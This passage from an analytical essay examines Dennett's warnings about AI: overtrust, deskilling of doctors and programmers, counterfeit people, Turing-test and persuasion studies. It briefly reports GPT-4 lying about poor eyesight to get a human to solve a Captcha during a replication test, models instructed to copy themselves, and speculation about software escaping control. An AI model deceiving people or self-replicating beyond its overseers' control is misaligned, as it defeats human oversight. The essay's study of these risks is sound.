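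Doctors can trust a system too much or too little. In a 2024 trial in *JAMA Network Open*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians diagnostic cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so most of the potential benefit was lost when doctors used the model themselves. This may be partly because the researchers wrote better instructions for the model than the doctors did, but some doctors probably also saw a correct answer and did not adopt it.

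These results complicate general advice to trust machines less. As in the hospital example, doctors gain from overruling a reliable system only if they can identify its mistakes, and trusting it less does not give them that ability.

### What reduces overreliance

Shaw and Nave tested whether people would check more carefully if they had a reason to. In their third experiment, they paid participants for correct answers and told them after each question how they had done. Performance improved, but wrong answers from the assistant still reduced accuracy. Carelessness therefore explains some, but probably not all, of the effect.

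Changing how doctors see the advice has also helped. In a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, half saw ChatGPT's recommendations alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and numerical rating from three other language models. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Doctors who saw the added information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning. It helped them see which recommendations to check, without addressing whether ChatGPT understood medicine. However, doctors who use the ratings are partly trusting the three models that produce them, and those models may miss the same errors.

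In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made people either commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for the recommendation, or ask for it. These measures reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but people liked them less. A company that wants to please its customers may therefore have little reason to adopt them.

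### Does belief in understanding cause overtrust?

Most of this evidence concerns people who fail to check a machine's output or misjudge its reliability. It does not show that they do so because they think the machine understands. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the physicians' trial, lists possible causes of uncritical acceptance, including long shifts, reduced vigilance in difficult cases, the spreading of responsibility, overconfidence in technology, and leaving mental effort to the machine. Only overconfidence in technology is close to Dennett's explanation, and a doctor can be overconfident in a scanner without believing that it understands anything.

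Shaw and Nave found that people with higher trust in AI surrendered more often. This is also weaker evidence than Dennett needs, because someone may trust a system for its record, as people trust a calculator, without having any opinion about whether it understands.

The most relevant study is *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), by Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming. They asked 410 people to rate a language model's mental capacities, then let them revise their answers to a decision task after seeing the model's advice. People who credited the model with more intelligence, including reasoning and planning, were more likely to take its advice. People who credited it with more consciousness were no more likely to take it, and those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as emotions, were somewhat less likely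 to.

These results partly support Dennett. Reasoning and planning are close to what he meant by understanding, and people who credit a model with them are more likely to follow its advice. But following advice is not necessarily overtrust, because the advice may be good. The belief may not have come first either, since people may call a model intelligent because they have found its advice useful. The results also suggest that Cog and a diagnostic system do not produce the same illusion. Someone who thinks a machine is alive, as Dennett's assistant briefly did, need not think that its judgment is sound.

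Dennett could reply that a questionnaire measures the wrong thing. In 2019 he called the urge to attribute humanlike thought to apparent agents "almost overpoweringly strong", and people might act on it while denying that the machine understands. Weizenbaum's secretary presumably knew that ELIZA was a program. This reply is plausible but makes his explanation harder to test, because any case of overtrust could then count as evidence of a belief the person denies. Treating a machine as if it had beliefs, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, also does not always mislead people, since it often predicts the machine's behaviour well.

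Researchers could test the explanation without asking people what they believe. They could give two groups the same assistant and the same accurate figures on its past performance, but tell one group that it understands the subject and the other that it matches patterns in text. Both groups would then see some wrong answers that they could catch with a little work. If the first group caught fewer of them, Dennett would have good evidence that people overtrust a machine because they believe it understands. If both groups caught equally few, and the descriptions had changed what people believed, telling the public that machines are clueless would probably do little to make people check their answers.

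## Losing skills to machines

Dennett's second condition for handing mental drudgery to machines is that people keep their own abilities from wasting away. This condition matters more than his 2015 essay suggests, because people can check a machine's answer only if they still have the skill to do so. In Brockman's transcript of the 2019 debate, Dennett worried that long before anyone built a superintelligence, people would depend so heavily on lesser machines that they would become "fragile and brittle". He called this "the GPS problem magnified", because people were already losing the ability to read maps.

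### Which losses matter

Deskilling of this kind can happen to a person or to a whole society. A driver who relies on GPS for years may forget how to read a map, though she could probably relearn with some practice. Her daughter, who has always driven with GPS, may never learn and would need a teacher. If everyone who could read maps died, there would be no teachers, and society would have to work the skill out again from whatever records it had kept.

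Dennett asked the debate audience whether anyone knew an algorithm for finding square roots. He had learned one in about eighth grade, and said nobody bothers with it now that calculators have a button for it. He expected many more important talents to disappear in the same way, except among "cranky craftsmen" like those who can still forge a horseshoe.

Losing the square-root algorithm does very little harm. Anyone can look it up when they need it, and someone who has never seen it can still catch a faulty calculator by multiplying its answer by itself. One ancient method takes only a few lines. Finding the square root of 10 can start with a guess of 3. Dividing 10 by 3 gives 3.3333, and the average of the two, 3.1667, is a better guess. Dividing 10 by that gives 3.1579, and averaging again gives 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places.

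A diagnosis has no such simple check. A doctor needs much the same knowledge to notice that a machine has missed a rare disease as to diagnose it herself. If she stops diagnosing, she also loses the ability to check the machine. In the hospital example, overruling the system helped only because the doctor was better at unusual cases. If lack of practice lowers her accuracy on them from 60% to the system's 40%, overruling it can no longer help, however well she recognises such cases. The system's lead over a doctor working alone would also grow from seven percentage points to nine, although the system had not improved. A hospital that compared the two would then see a stronger case for deferring to the system, because its earlier deference had weakened the doctor's skills.

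### Doctors after a period with AI

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skills this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

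Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen. The centres then switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate in 648 examinations without AI was 22.4%, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

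The doctors may have become worse, but the patients had also changed. At the start of 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done without AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but more than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for their examination.

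The examinations with AI give a further reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below their rate of 28.4% before it was introduced. An earlier trial of the same device had found a relative increase in detection of about 20%. If the effect was the same in Poland, doctors working without AI in early 2022 should have found adenomas in about 21% of patients (25.3 ÷ 1.2). Their actual rate was slightly higher, so on this calculation a change in the patients could account for the whole fall. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their comparison groups had already become worse at working without it.

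"Use it or lose it" also fits the Polish results badly. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, so they were hardly out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a lost skill, and it might pass quickly.

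A Norwegian trial gives some support to that idea. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so the table's figures for the two countries are not directly comparable. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

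| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days between AI use) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about equally well throughout. The inexperienced ones did better with AI, and after adjustment for differences between doctors, their rate without it was almost the same as at the start. These results are fairly good evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors, though a small one could have been missed. They are less reassuring about beginners, who should have improved with about 17 months of further practice, so an unchanged rate could mean that AI held back their learning. Three of the seven beginners also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last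 phase.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling in medicine, the Polish one. Some evidence also supports Dennett's GPS example. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. Poor navigators might use GPS more, so the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in the meantime. This makes it more plausible that GPS was the cause, but 13 people are too few to settle the question.

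### Skills people never acquire

Experiments on learning are more convincing because researchers can randomly assign who gets the machine. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand high school students practising mathematics. The trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students used an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4, some used a version that acted as a tutor, and some worked without AI.

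During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot earned grades 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor earned grades 127% higher. When the researchers then tested everyone without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the tutor, which gave hints but not answers, did about as well on the test as those who had practised alone. The tutor's design prevented most of the harm, but its students learned no more than those without AI, despite their much higher practice grades.

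Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A page of correct answers gives a student an obvious reason to think she understands the subject, so she may not notice a missing skill and correct it.

Professionals can miss out on learning too. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request, but they did not finish significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%.

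The gap was largest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and explain mistakes in code. Programmers without AI had more practice fixing errors because they ran into a median of three during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. If a company leaves coding to AI and keeps programmers to review the results, those programmers will need this skill.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Twelve programmers relied on it to write or repair their code, and scored an average of about 33%. Another twelve asked it for explanations or concepts, and averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. Four people in the first group, who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code, averaged 24% and took 31 minutes on average, longer than people without AI. But the programmers chose how to use the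 assistant, and those who asked for explanations might have learned more under any conditions.

The experiment took about an hour, and the participants had no need to use Trio again. Shen and Tamkin had also told them to work as fast as possible, which probably discouraged some from stopping to learn. The experiment shows that finishing a task with AI can leave a person without the skill that the task would normally teach, but not that such gaps add up over a career. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, so some programmers had apparently come to avoid working unaided, even when paid to do it.

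### When nobody is left to teach

No experiment can show a whole society losing a skill, but small fields have lost skills. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons had forgotten how to make a material, code-named Fogbank, that it needed to refurbish old warheads. The agency had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers took years to recover it. They found that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance the first makers had not known and so could not have recorded. In Dennett's terms, the first makers had competence without full comprehension, and part of that competence lay in materials and habits that nobody had thought to write down.

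Skills can disappear from a profession without any single employer causing it. A firm that uses AI for junior work saves money immediately, but the resulting shortage of senior staff fifteen years later affects everyone. The firm may also not notice that skills are being lost. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data companies now collect show how people use skills they already have far better than whether new people are acquiring them. Experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people are adopting AI. The paper argues that nobody has a good way to tell whether AI is already eroding learning at that scale, and it does not claim that this is happening.

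A demanding test without AI is one way for a profession to find out how many of its members still have a skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests that does not enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower growth in skill. This was not true of users on the rosters of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. One explanation is that people must perform without AI to qualify, so the contests select those who have used it to learn. The data are observational, so they cannot show that the contests caused anyone to learn.

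### When the systems fail

Dennett also feared a sudden Internet crash, which he thought would cause panic and could destroy society in a few days. Spain and Portugal experienced something close to the start of this on 28 April 2025, when their shared electricity grid collapsed within seconds at about half past twelve. Trains stopped, traffic lights went out and card payments failed. Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, recorded that Internet traffic fell by about 90% in Portugal and 80% in Spain within five hours.

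The public mostly stayed calm. People walked home, paid in cash and listened to battery-powered radios, though some stockpiled food and water. Authorities linked several deaths to the blackout, including some from generator fumes. Operators had restored the transmission grid in Portugal by about midnight and in Spain by about four in the morning.

This is good evidence that losing the Internet for most of a day does not cause general panic, even when the electricity goes too. It is weaker evidence about Dennett's "few days", because over that time hospital generators would need more fuel and shops would need deliveries. The recovery also depended on specialist engineers, who had to restart the grid in stages using connections to France and Morocco and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. Very few people in either country could do this, but they were enough because grid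 operators plan and train for it. A society can depend on a skill that hardly anyone has if it knows who those people are and keeps them in practice.

A blackout is also obvious to everyone, so people know to fall back on their own judgment. They get no such signal from an AI system that keeps running while its answers get worse, and they may rely on it for years before they suspect a problem. This kind of failure is a more serious version of Dennett's worry than an Internet crash, because only people who still have the skill can detect it.

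### An old trade

People have exchanged skills for tools throughout history and have usually gained from it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. It probably did weaken some kinds of memory, but few readers would give up books to get them back. In the 2019 debate, Chalmers was cheerful about his own dependence on machines. He said that half of his memories were on his phone or in the cloud, and he called the systems that held them an "exo-cortex". On this view, his memory has moved rather than shrunk. But he admitted that the companies that owned those systems held a large part of his mind and that he had to trust them.

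The historical reply works well for tools that rarely fail or whose failures are easy to see. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and a reader can compare a book with other books. The reply works less well for a tool that is often right, sometimes wrong, and hard to correct without the skill it replaces. Earlier tools also tended to free people for more demanding work. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which freed accountants from calculation to think about tax strategy. This worked because accountants could understand tax without continuing to add up figures themselves. But doing diagnosis or programming may be the main way people gain the judgment to supervise it.

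If so, someone has to bear the burden of practice that the machine has made unnecessary. A hospital could switch its AI off on some days, but if the AI helps doctors find more adenomas, they would miss more on those days. Doctors could instead practise on recordings of old examinations with known results. That would put no patient at risk, and regular scores would show each doctor whether her skill was slipping.

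## From clueless machines to counterfeit people

In most of the 2015 essay's examples, everyone knows they are dealing with a machine. A doctor who defers to Watson, for instance, does not mistake it for a human colleague. By 2019 Dennett was also blaming the people who made machines seem human, and by 2023 he thought that machines passing as people were the most pressing danger in AI.

### The Turing test and false advertising

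Dennett traced the problem to Alan Turing, one of his heroes. Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a way to decide whether a machine is intelligent. In his version, the judge questions two hidden witnesses at once, a person and a machine, and each tries to persuade the judge that it is the person. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

The Turing test requires the machine to deceive the judge, while the human witness only has to be honest. In Brockman's transcript of the 2019 debate, Dennett said he regretted that the test "puts a premium on deception". An engineer can improve a machine's chances by making it more capable or by disguising it better, and disguise is usually easier. Dennett used the term "Disneyfication" for this disguise, the humanlike touches that charm people who don't know how the machine works. In his essay that year, he wrote that the Loebner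 Prize competitions had shown how easily simple tricks fool even very intelligent people. He wanted the AI community to condemn humanlike touches as false advertising.

A machine can be falsely advertised even to people who know it is a machine. Dennett's example in the debate was the care of old people, which others expected to become the main market for AI. Old people would want a companion as well as help with meals and washing, so companies would have good commercial reasons to make the machine endearing. Dennett disliked the idea of millions of people settling for a fake companion. They might know it was a machine, but it would still appear to care about them when it did not.

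The 2019 essay also considered people who would use machines to exploit others, which the 2015 essay had not. Dennett quoted Norbert Wiener's warning that one group of people could use machines "helpless by themselves" to increase its control over the rest. He thought such dangers were already widespread, and that destroying a reputation for credibility is much easier than protecting one.

### The argument of 2023

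Language models improved much faster than Dennett had expected. In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, an interview about his 2023 memoir, he said they were "largely unanticipated, certainly by me". In 2019 he had told the debate audience he was not deathly afraid, because autonomous AI was so far off. Now he called himself an alarmist and said he was devoting almost all his energy to the subject. He died in April 2024. *Daniel Dennett’s last interview* (Carter, 2024) appeared days later under a headline about AI and the end of human civilisation.

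*The Atlantic* published Dennett's *The Problem With Counterfeit People* on 16 May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. He called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". His argument, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* and by his critics, has seven steps.

1. Societies have always treated counterfeiting money as a serious crime, because it undermines the trust on which they depend.
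2. AI now allows anybody to make counterfeit people, who can pass as real in many digital settings.
3. People find it almost impossible not to treat something that talks sensibly as a person, and experts are no exception.
4. Even if people learn reliable ways to expose the fakes, the damage to trust will be enormous.
5. Powerful people, companies and governments will use these systems to control attention. Counterfeit people will play on voters' fears and talk them into policies that make them still easier to manipulate, or voters will simply stop paying attention.
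6. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, which this would destroy.
7. The systems can reproduce and therefore evolve, so people could lose control of them.

Dennett concluded that the law should forbid making counterfeit people and passing them along, with watermarks to expose them and severe penalties for offenders.

The third step relies on the intentional stance, which Dennett had recommended for fifty years. In 2023 he presented it as a weakness that others can exploit. The two views are compatible. Until recently, only people could hold a sensible conversation, so no one had a reason to separate "it has beliefs" from "it is one of us".

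The third and fourth steps are compatible, because people who can't help trusting fakes can still lose trust later. A man who learns that his online friend of six months is a program may then refuse to believe the next stranger who writes to him, even though that stranger is real.

Reliable detection would not prevent this. Suppose a check catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real people. If fakes are rare, say 10 in every 1,000 correspondents, the check flags 9 of them along with 99 real people, so eleven out of twelve correspondents it flags are real. If fakes are common, say 500 in every 1,000, it passes 450 real people and 50 fakes, so a correspondent who passes still has a one in ten chance of being fake.

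### Software that reproduces

Dennett's 2015 essay described AI as a mindless slave, so his later claim that it can reproduce is a large change. He argued to Tufts Now that software copies itself or gets copied with high fidelity and mutates very quickly, and that anything with both properties will evolve.

Dennett borrowed a distinction from Charles Darwin, who observed that domesticating a species means controlling its reproduction. Rats, pigeons and bedbugs are synanthropic, meaning that they have evolved to live well alongside people, who do not control their breeding. Feral pigs descend from domesticated ones but have escaped that control, and can be very destructive. Dennett said that "feral synanthropic software" had already arrived. He also cited Susan Blackmore's idea of "tremes", technological patterns that other software can copy without any human mind taking part.

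This kind of evolution requires selection as well as copying and mutation. Some variants must leave more copies than others because of how they differ. In 2023 companies did most of the selecting, since they chose which models to train, sell and switch off. By Darwin's criterion, those models were closer to domesticated cattle than to rats. Companies have less control over models that they release for anyone to download and modify.

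Users can also influence which software survives. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it to paying customers within days. The model's likeability helped it survive, and this did not require the model to have any desire to survive. Dennett's comparison with synanthropic animals would predict this sort of selection, although OpenAI still made the decision.

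Dennett's evidence that software had escaped control was weak. He told Tufts Now that GPT-4 had apparently worked out that people were testing it, evaded control, and tricked a human into solving a Captcha (a puzzle websites use to keep programs out) by claiming to have poor eyesight. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the lie as part of an outside group's test of whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. The group found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself.

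Later models did better. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The researchers had told the models to do this and had supplied a computer and the software to operate it. The experiment supports Dennett's claim that software can copy itself without a person carrying out each step, but it did not test whether the copies would vary, compete or spread against anyone's wishes.

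### What changed after 2015

Dennett never gave up the main ideas of the 2015 essay, that people overestimate machines and could lose control of their lives to machines that bear them no malice. A program posing as a lonely widow can deceive a man without wanting anything from him, just as a GPS receiver can weaken a driver's memory without wanting to.

However, the harm he feared in 2015 was mainly a bad decision, such as a wrong diagnosis that a doctor was afraid to overrule. By 2023 he feared a loss of trust, which can hurt even people who never use AI, because others may stop believing that they are real. He also now blamed companies, whereas each person in the 2015 story has a good reason for the next step. The subtitle of the *Atlantic* essay accuses companies that generate fake people of "an immoral act of vandalism". *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) notes how scathing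 Dennett was about Google, OpenAI and an AI community that included many of his admirers.

The two warnings overlap only partly. The table sorts four invented cases by whether people know they are dealing with AI and whether the AI can do the job.

| | Within its competence | Beyond its competence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed as AI | An airline's labelled chatbot rebooks a cancelled flight. Neither warning applies. | A hospital lets a diagnostic system settle cases unlike any in its tests. Only the 2015 warning applies. |
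| Not disclosed | A campaign's program poses as a neighbour and argues accurately for a tax cut. Only the 2023 warning applies. | A program posing as a pharmacist recommends a dangerous dose. Both warnings apply. |

The campaign's program makes no mistakes, so the 2015 essay gives no reason to object to it. But it misleads the voter into thinking that somebody with a similar house and tax bill has considered the matter and decided in favour, when no such person exists. In the hospital, everybody already knows that the system is a machine, so a law against counterfeit people would not help the patients.

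A more accurate diagnostic system can safely decide more cases, which reduces the danger Dennett described in 2015. But technical progress can increase the danger he described in 2023, because a more capable language model is easier to mistake for a person.

### Can a counterfeit person have real beliefs?

Many philosophers first reacted to the *Atlantic* essay by objecting that Dennett wasn't entitled to the word "counterfeit". They argued that if the intentional stance reliably predicts what a chatbot does, then on his own theory its beliefs are as real as anyone's. One commenter at Daily Nous wondered what Dennett could say to someone who finds it useful to treat counterfeit people as real.

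Another commenter there pointed out that Dennett complains about counterfeit people, not counterfeit intentional systems, and that he never held that people and intentional systems were the same. Schliesser finds this distinction in Dennett's 1971 article on intentional systems. Every person is an intentional system, so whatever is true of all intentional systems is true of people, but what is true of people may not be true of other intentional systems. For example, a chess computer can be treated as wanting to protect its queen, but that doesn't make it a person who can owe a debt.

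A counterfeit person may have genuine beliefs and still be a fake. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that it is a nurse with twenty years' experience. He can predict its replies quite well by treating it as something that believes his symptoms are mild, but his predictions will soon go wrong if he treats it as a nurse, because it doesn't work on a ward and has no licence to lose. He is wrong to rely on it as he would on someone who must answer for bad advice.

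The legal scholar John Danaher also rejects the charge of hypocrisy in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He adds that treating current AI as having humanlike beliefs works in some contexts and fails in others. He argues that part of Dennett's worry would remain even if the machines were persons in every important respect. A politician with a million obedient followers is dangerous whether they are artificial or human, and AI makes such a following easier to assemble and control.

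This defence works, but it means the label "counterfeit" might not always apply. Dennett believed that robots could in principle become persons. If a machine one day deserved to sign its own contracts, it would no longer be a counterfeit, and a law against making it would need a different justification.

### Money, democracy and the educated

Schliesser doubts that counterfeit money did as much harm to society as Dennett assumes. It mainly hurt rulers, who needed to control the currency they used to pay salaries and collect taxes. When gold and silver were scarce, false coins could even help trade. He notes that the death penalty for forgery disappeared in the nineteenth century, as sovereignty passed from rulers to parliaments and peoples. He suspects that a pluralist society can survive more forgery than a king can.

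Tim Worstall, a reader commenting under Schliesser's post, distinguished two kinds of false coin. Some contained cheaper metal and cheated whoever accepted them. Others contained the proper metal but came from the wrong mint, and so cheated only the ruler out of his fee. Danaher uses this distinction to ask whose interests counterfeit people threaten. On Dennett's view of persons, though, they all belong to the first kind, because even a perfect imitation of a friend can't bear the consequences of what it says, as people rely on a friend to do.

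Danaher suggests that counterfeit people threaten a "cognitive elite" of highly educated professionals, himself included. He cites early studies in which generative AI helped less skilled workers most and sometimes barely helped the most skilled. If AI erodes the advantage that an expensive education used to give, educated people have a selfish reason to dislike it. Danaher presents this as speculation and accepts that it does not refute Dennett's fears about manipulation. The explanation also does not fit Dennett well, since he was 81 and retired when he wrote the essay, and he told Tufts Now that lost jobs were not the most pressing problem.

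Schliesser has a more serious objection to the sixth step. He thinks no large democracy has ever rested on the informed consent of the governed, and that none could. Most voters know little about most policies, and parties, newspapers, interest groups and officials partly make up for this. Counterfeit people who misinform voters would therefore worsen an old problem rather than destroy something democracies now have.

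But those institutions need to know whom they are hearing from. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comment on its plan to repeal rules on Internet providers. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. One college student had submitted over 7 million of them under invented names. Officials could hardly learn what citizens thought from that record, however well informed the real commenters were.

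The case also supports a common reply to Dennett, that this kind of fraud doesn't require humanlike AI. The fake comments used stock text and simple software. Language models make such fraud easier to do well, because they can word each comment differently and answer follow-up questions. That is a change of degree, but a large enough one could leave an agency unable to hold open consultations.

Schliesser also worries that fear of deception could lead governments to overreact. Requiring people to prove their identity before saying anything online would hinder counterfeit people, but it would also hinder anyone who needed to speak anonymously. He points out that much of public life, such as legislative votes and weddings, still takes place in person, where programs cannot go. He thinks this gives societies some time to write careful laws.

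### Passing as human

An early test of whether a machine could pass as a particular person used Dennett himself. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser asked him ten philosophical questions, then put the same questions to a version of GPT-3 they had trained further on his writings. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes how 425 participants tried to tell Dennett's answer from four by the machine. People without a background in philosophy did about as well as guessing (20%), and 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time.

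If the experts either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random among the five, a score of 51% means they recognised it about 39% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51). *From Text to Discovery* (2026) notes that experts distinguished the texts less clearly than expected. Danaher suspects, from Dennett's memoir, that this experience may have contributed to Dennett's alarm. The participants judged single answers and could not question the machine, so the experiment does not show that it could have kept up the imitation in conversation.

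Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's setup of a judge and two witnesses. They recruited 126 students and 158 online participants, who played 1,023 games. In each game, the judge messaged a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the person. A machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would score 50%.

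| Machine | Judges who took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without | 21% |

The researchers told all the language models to convince the judge that they were human. The persona was an additional instruction to write like a shy young person who uses slang and knows Internet culture. It doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model more intelligent, which supports Dennett's complaint that the test rewards disguise. The result also supports his decision to blame people, because a person has to write the instruction.

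Dennett could have replied that these judges did not use the test well. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their reasons most often concerned style, such as a witness's typing errors. Judges did best when they said something strange or tried a known trick for making a language model ignore its instructions. The median game lasted just over four minutes and contained eight messages, far from the searching interrogation Dennett had in mind when he doubted a computer would ever pass.

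For Dennett's 2023 argument, however, the easy version of the test matters more, because strangers on the Internet mostly exchange small talk and seldom interrogate each other. They are also less suspicious than the judges, who knew that one of their two partners was a machine. But a swindler or a political campaign may need to keep up the pretence for weeks, and a five-minute game provides little evidence of whether a machine can do that.

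### Persuasion without disguise

Counterfeit people could subvert a democracy only if they could change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations involving 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human.

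The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and stood to win up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than they did. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI, they narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21p and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

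Seeming human does not appear to explain the AI's advantage. It normally wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, which no person could do. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, participants rated it as more human, but it persuaded them less and lost its advantage over the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

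The limits changed several things at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of seeming human. No group learned that its partner was AI, either. But the team cites a separate study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Together, these results support Danaher's doubt, raised at the end of his post, that the threat to freedom comes mainly from AI's resemblance to people.

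That doubt affects the fifth step of Dennett's argument but not the fourth. The loss of trust in the fourth step requires disguise, because people who always knew when they were talking to AI would have no reason to suspect each other. The manipulation in the fifth step may not require it, since a labelled chatbot that makes forty claims in ten minutes, some of them false, could influence a voter just as much as a fake neighbour. A ban on counterfeit people would not cover such a chatbot.

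The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation is therefore unlikely to lead anyone into the subjugation Dennett predicted. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas most voters would not spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a stranger.

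Dennett expected the powerful to benefit most, and the team sees two ways this could happen. Rich organisations could afford the most persuasive systems, or the companies that build them could decide which positions the systems will produce arguments for. But if persuasive AI becomes cheap, it could also help a small charity compete with a large one.

### Machines that seem conscious

People sometimes treat a machine as a person even when nobody has deceived them about what it is. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* describes the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who worked on the chatbot LaMDA. In 2022 he told the *Washington Post* that it was conscious, had feelings, and was in an important sense like a real person. Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. One case doesn't show how common the mistake is, but it clearly illustrates Dennett's claim that expertise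 doesn't protect people from making it.

Dennett had foreseen this at the 2019 debate in Brockman's transcript. The robot Cog had alarmed visitors just by following them across the room with its eyes, and Chalmers mentioned research suggesting that eyes do more than any other feature to make people think something is conscious. Dennett predicted that the public would be easily convinced that robots were conscious and had moral rights, and that it would be hard to persuade them otherwise.

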